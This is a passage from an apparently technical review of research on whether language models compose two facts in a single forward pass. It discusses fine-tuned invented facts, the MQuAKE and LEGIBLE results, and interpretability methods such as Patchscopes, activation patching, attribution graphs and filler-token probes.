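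The amount of training data may also matter. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks on questions with two to four hops. The networks learned to answer in one pass, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. So 693 chains may be too few to teach a model this skill, even if they are enough to reveal it in a model that already has it.

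### Can fine-tuned facts stand in for natural ones?

Whether a model's failure on invented facts carries over to ordinary use depends on how similar those facts are to the ones it learned before. Yang and colleagues, who built SOCRATES from real facts, object to teaching models invented ones because fine-tuning can have side effects, including more hallucination, poorer learning and less efficient use of what the model knows. They also argue that an experiment that teaches facts in a special way can't show how much silent reasoning emerges from ordinary pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

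Balesni and colleagues anticipated an objection of this kind. They point to the reversal curse, which researchers have found in models pretrained on natural text, models pretrained on large amounts of synthetic text, and models fine-tuned on synthetic facts. This is evidence that the two kinds of learning are similar, but it concerns only one shared failure, and they could still differ in others. Balesni and colleagues' own results suggest that they do, since models could use a fact about Scala as a second hop but not a fact about Hay. The varied paraphrases and the models' success with written steps show that the models had learned the facts in a usable form, but only for written reasoning.

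Karmim and colleagues provide better support for Balesni and colleagues' side. Their models learned every fact in pretraining and still failed to combine them, so the failure isn't limited to facts taught by fine-tuning. They found the same failure in models of 124 million to 774 million parameters and in a network with a more modern, Llama-style design. But their largest model had less than a tenth of the parameters of Llama 3 8B, and the people in their data were as isolated as Russ and Hay. A model's ability to combine facts may depend on how many kinds of context a thing appears in, whichever stage of training teaches it.

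Shi's experiments support the other side by suggesting that ordinary fine-tuning stores even a fact about a familiar bridge in a form that is hard to use. Most of the experiments use MQuAKE, a set of questions that depend on changed facts. For example, a model might learn that a person is now a citizen of Japan and then have to name the head of state of that person's country. Shi tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On chains made from their own knowledge, they answered 51% to 54% of the questions correctly. When the first fact came from plain fine-tuning, they answered 30% correctly, although they recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. In a quarter to a half of their errors, the fine-tuned models gave the bridge itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a person.

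Part of that gap may come from shortcuts. Text about a politician often mentions the head of state of the same country, so models may answer some questions about facts they already know without composing those facts. A changed citizenship has no such text behind it. Shi's next step, a method called LEGIBLE, is more persuasive. It adds a training term that pulls the model's internal state for "the country of citizenship of" the person towards its state when it reads the word "Japan". The training uses no two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues had tried something similar, but their target was the word to be produced or its input vector.

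| Immediate two-hop answers | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE: the model's own knowledge | 51% | 54% |
| MQuAKE: plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% |
| MQuAKE: LEGIBLE | 62% | 71% |
| Balesni and colleagues' questions: plain fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Balesni and colleagues' questions: LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |

On Balesni and colleagues' questions, Llama went from a quarter of its ceiling to almost three quarters, so much of the apparent inability to reason came from how fine-tuning had stored the fact. The MQuAKE scores are generous, because Shi gives credit if either of two wordings of a question gets the right answer, and accepts that answer anywhere in ten tokens of output. A model could write "Japan" first and then use it to reach the answer. The ranking stayed the same when Shi also rejected replies that named the bridge or the old answer, but LEGIBLE fell to 45% for Llama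 and 50% for Qwen, and scores on the models' own knowledge fell to 30% and 35%.

LEGIBLE changes the model to make the invented fact usable, so the result doesn't settle how well these models combine facts they learned naturally. The method also doesn't fix the experiment with two invented facts. It copies the state a model is in when it reads a familiar name, and the model may have no useful state to copy for an invented bridge like Hay.

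Increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters doesn't seem to remove the problem. On MQuAKE, accuracy after plain fine-tuning rose from 30% in the smaller Qwen2.5 model to 38% in the larger one, while accuracy from the models' own knowledge rose from 54% to 61%. LEGIBLE reached 78% in the larger model. But 14 billion parameters is still small. The strongest model that Balesni and colleagues taught two invented facts was GPT-4o, which also did badly on SOCRATES. Nobody seems to have repeated that test on a model as strong as Gemini 3 Pro, which answers nearly half of Greenblatt's unusual combinations of real facts without filler. GPT-4o's failure in 2024 is weak evidence about what such a model would do with Russ and Hay.

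## Looking inside the model for the intermediate step

A model can name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas either by retrieving Texas first or by going straight from Dallas to Austin, and the answer is the same in both cases. Testers can narrow down the possible routes without looking inside the model by searching corpora, ablating prompts and using invented facts. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine the network as it answers to look for the route it takes.

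Researchers can ask whether the intermediate step appears anywhere in the network's internal state, and whether the answer depends on it. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested these separately with prompts that ask for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". A model might internally identify the singer as Stevie Wonder without using that information to find his mother.

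### Reading out the bridge

As a transformer processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which every layer updates. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from hidden states, such as the bridge entity. If the probe predicts well on new questions, the states contain information about the bridge entity. But the probe may be inferring the bridge entity from other information in the states. If its training examples include many Texan cities, it can learn that Dallas is in Texas and then predict "Texas" from a state that contains only "Dallas".

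Patchscopes uses the model itself to decode its hidden states, so it needs no trained classifier. The researcher writes a prompt that lists a few names, such as Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, with short descriptions, and ends with a placeholder. A hidden state from the two-hop question then replaces the placeholder's state, and the model continues the text. If the continuation describes John Lennon, the copied state probably encoded him.

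Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used this method on prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they compared a few hundred questions that the model got right with a few hundred that it got wrong despite knowing both facts. They read the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine", the phrase that describes the bridge.

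| Model | Bridge found when the answer was right | Bridge found when it was wrong | Average layer where it first appeared, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 |

In half of the models, the bridge appeared about as often when the model failed as when it succeeded. Finding a representation of Lennon in the network is therefore poor evidence that the model used it to reach the answer. Reading "the performer of Imagine" may activate that representation whether or not the later layers use it.

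The percentages are rough. Patchscopes can miss a bridge that the hidden state encodes too faintly for the model to name, so Yang and colleagues, who used the method on SOCRATES, treat their rates as a lower bound. But the procedure also has many chances to succeed. Biran and colleagues copied the state from every layer into every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time, about 3,000 attempts per question for a 32-layer model. They counted a question as a success if any attempt worked. A state copied into an earlier layer also passes through more layers than it had left in the original run, so the model may finish the first lookup while describing the state. Counting how often the same procedure produces a similar wrong name, such as another musician's, would show how much these extra chances matter.

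Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, using questions whose individual facts the model knew. They recovered the intermediate answer more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which matches the much higher scores that models get on country questions. The prompt's original list of examples began with Syria, which they replaced with the video game StarCraft so that a country in the prompt would not skew the result. The prompt may still disadvantage years, because a year is an unusual entry in a list of names with descriptions. The result makes it more plausible that models answer country questions by first identifying the country, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the answers depended on this step.

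### Which answer the model learns first

The training record also offers evidence about how a model reaches its answer. OLMo 7B's developers published its training text and 557 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Yang and colleagues could therefore confirm, without relying on a proxy corpus, that a question's head and answer entities had never appeared in the same training sequence.

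For 110 such questions, OLMo knew both single facts at some stage and didn't seem to be guessing at any stage. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point. In 12 of the 13, the correct two-hop answer appeared only after the model had learned both single facts, as it should if the model builds the answer from them. In the other case, the answer came too early for that explanation.

If a model got the three answers right in random order, the two-hop answer would come last in about four of the 13 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain 12. But the two-hop question is also the hardest of the three, so a model would probably get it right last however it reached the answer. Testing 557 checkpoints also gives the model many chances to get an answer right by luck. Yang and colleagues consider the set too small for quantitative analysis. It is more useful as a few examples in which the most obvious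 shortcut was impossible.

### Changing the bridge and watching the answer

Activation patching directly tests whether a model's answer depends on the intermediate step. The researcher saves a hidden state from one run and inserts it into another, so the later layers work from the altered state. *CaKE* (2025), a paper on editing facts in models, used a prompt asking for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It replaced the model's internal representation of France, at the last token of the prompt, with one of China. If the model uses the country to find the currency, it should now answer "renminbi". Such swaps had the predicted effect more than 80% of the time in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

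A successful swap is stronger evidence than reading out France, because we can predict the particular new answer it should produce. However, the state at the last token may hold everything the network has gathered for its answer, including any direct link from the Eiffel Tower to the euro, so the swap may erase that link along with France. The experiment therefore shows that the later layers can turn a country into its currency, but it is weaker evidence that they did so in the original run.

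Damaging a state is less informative than swapping it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) adds random noise to the model's representation of the head entity, then copies the resulting corrupted states into a normal run, one position and layer at a time. It measures

effect = probability of the right answer in the normal run − its probability after the patch

If a patch lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. A large effect shows that the answer depends on that state, but not that the state holds the bridge. For example, corrupting "Imagine" would also disrupt a shortcut that goes directly from the song to Yoko Ono.

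The same problem affects an experiment in which Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the end of "the performer of Imagine", seven layers at a time. Using this method and two others, they found important information passing between the two positions in 71% to 97% of cases. A model that takes the shortcut also needs information from the song's title, so blocking this attention would often disrupt its answer too.

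A swap can also change an answer by disrupting the network. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) controls for this in a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, working on chains of ten facts. Inserting the state for a different intermediate entity redirected the steps that followed, though how far the change reached varied. Inserting a state for the same entity, taken from a different chain, left the answer unchanged in more than 98% of cases. The redirection must therefore have come mainly from which entity the state represented.

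Other studies used patching to find out how small networks trained from scratch succeed or fail at combining facts. Yao and colleagues swapped only the entity at one hop of a four-hop question and concluded that their network looks up the bridges one after another across its layers. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* found that patching in the bridge didn't help a network on unfamiliar combinations until training had taught it to map each bridge to itself. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* patched in the same bridge from another context and concluded that two-hop ability emerges as a network's states for an entity become similar across contexts. These results favour Balesni and colleagues' explanation for the failures they saw with invented facts, a mismatch between the bridge as output and the bridge as input. But a commercial model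 may not fail for the same reason as an eight-layer network.

### Bridges that arrive too late

Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test whether models fail because they find the bridge only after the layers that store the second fact. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the network continue. For example, a state moved from layer 20 to layer 5 passes through the layers in between a second time, which gives the model another chance to look up the second fact.

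Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs to try. Some of those attempts may hit the right answer by luck, so the figures probably overestimate how many failures come from lateness. Nobody could know in advance which pair to use, and Biran and colleagues say the method isn't a practical way to get answers.

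The timing evidence is mixed. As the table shows, the bridge appeared later in wrong answers than in right ones in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and earlier in the other two. The claim in the paper's title therefore rests more on back-patching than on timing.

If many failures do occur because the model computes the intermediate step in too late a layer, a better prompt may not fix them. Solved examples can show a model what kind of reply to give, but they don't add layers. A low score when the model answers such questions immediately would then reflect a limit of the single forward pass, and the model would still need to write out its steps.

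### Two routes to the same answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, as it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that the model reasoned in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the answer.

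Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which map how parts of a computation influence one another on a given prompt. Because individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, they first trained a replacement model with 30 million units, called features, that often correspond to recognizable concepts. For the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital", making the model more likely to answer Austin.

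A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it on Claude. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features almost unchanged but weakened a separate group of features that make the model more likely to output a capital. When the researchers suppressed that group directly, the model's completions were no longer capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model output Sacramento.

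Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so the filter behind SOCRATES would discard this question. But the model did use the bridge, which confirms the suspicion that such a filter removes some questions that models answer by real composition.

Because the model uses both routes, a yes-or-no verdict on whether it reasoned in two steps is misleading. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 units to the network's score for Austin, the shortcut adds another 3, and the nearest rival, Houston, has 2. Austin still scores highest if the researcher removes either route. It would be wrong to conclude from removing only the Texas route that the model hadn't reasoned in two steps, or from removing only the shortcut that the shortcut played no part. It is better to report how much each removal lowers the probability of the answer. The California swap doesn't show how much each route contributes,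 since the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are a biased sample of successes. Their study can therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps without writing them out, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

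### What happens in the filler tokens

Internal tests can also help explain why meaningless text before the answer raises some scores. Baherwani and colleagues ran such tests on Qwen3-235B, whose weights are public. When the model had to count the variables in a short piece of code, a list of animal names helped it much more than a list of Fibonacci numbers.

Baherwani and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answer from hidden states averaged over the filler. At layer 75, the probe was right 70% of the time with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler, where chance was 20%. The animal names therefore seem to give the network somewhere to build up information about the answer, though Baherwani and colleagues caution that the model may not use it. Every reported probe accuracy is also a multiple of two thirds of a percentage point, which suggests only 150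 test questions, so the 14-point gain over no filler would be 21 questions.

They then copied the filler's hidden states from the run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. At every layer they report up to layer 30, this recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. The recovery fell to 40% at layer 60 and to zero from layer 70. They conclude that the early layers establish the benefit. But replacing all of the filler's states at the start of the network is almost the same as replacing the filler text, so nearly full recovery there is close to guaranteed. The later decline is more informative because it suggests that by layer 70 the rest of the network has already used what it can from the filler.

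On four-digit multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from reading any earlier text, including the question, and the gain from adding them remained. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the gain comes from extra work on the problem.

| Qwen3-235B, no solved examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Counting numbers as filler | 60.9% |
| The same filler, unable to read the question | 60.7% |

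A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems could be due to chance. But the filler also raised the average log-probability of the right answer, by 0.64 when its attention to the question was blocked and 0.63 when it wasn't. In another set of runs, the model scored 42% without filler, 50.4% with filler, and 49.5% with filler that couldn't attend to the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may help by changing token positions or how the network distributes its attention.

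Other models may gain for different reasons. Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from filler placed before the question, where the filler tokens can't attend to the question either. This fits the idea that Opus uses filler to work on the problem. But filler placed there also doesn't separate the question from the answer, so the result would also fit an effect of position. Blocking attention in Opus could distinguish the two explanations, but that requires access to its weights.

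### Models that outsiders can't open

None of these studies looked inside Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Every method here needs the hidden states, but outsiders testing these models see only replies and perhaps some token probabilities. The developers could run these tests and publish the results, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though others would have to trust the measurements.

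Someone who can only prompt the model can try to change the bridge by, for example, telling the model to suppose that Dallas is in California and asking for the capital of its state. If the model answers "Sacramento", it has used the bridge, but the prompt supplied it in writing. The answer therefore shows only that the model can do the second lookup, which the single-fact question about California's capital already tests.
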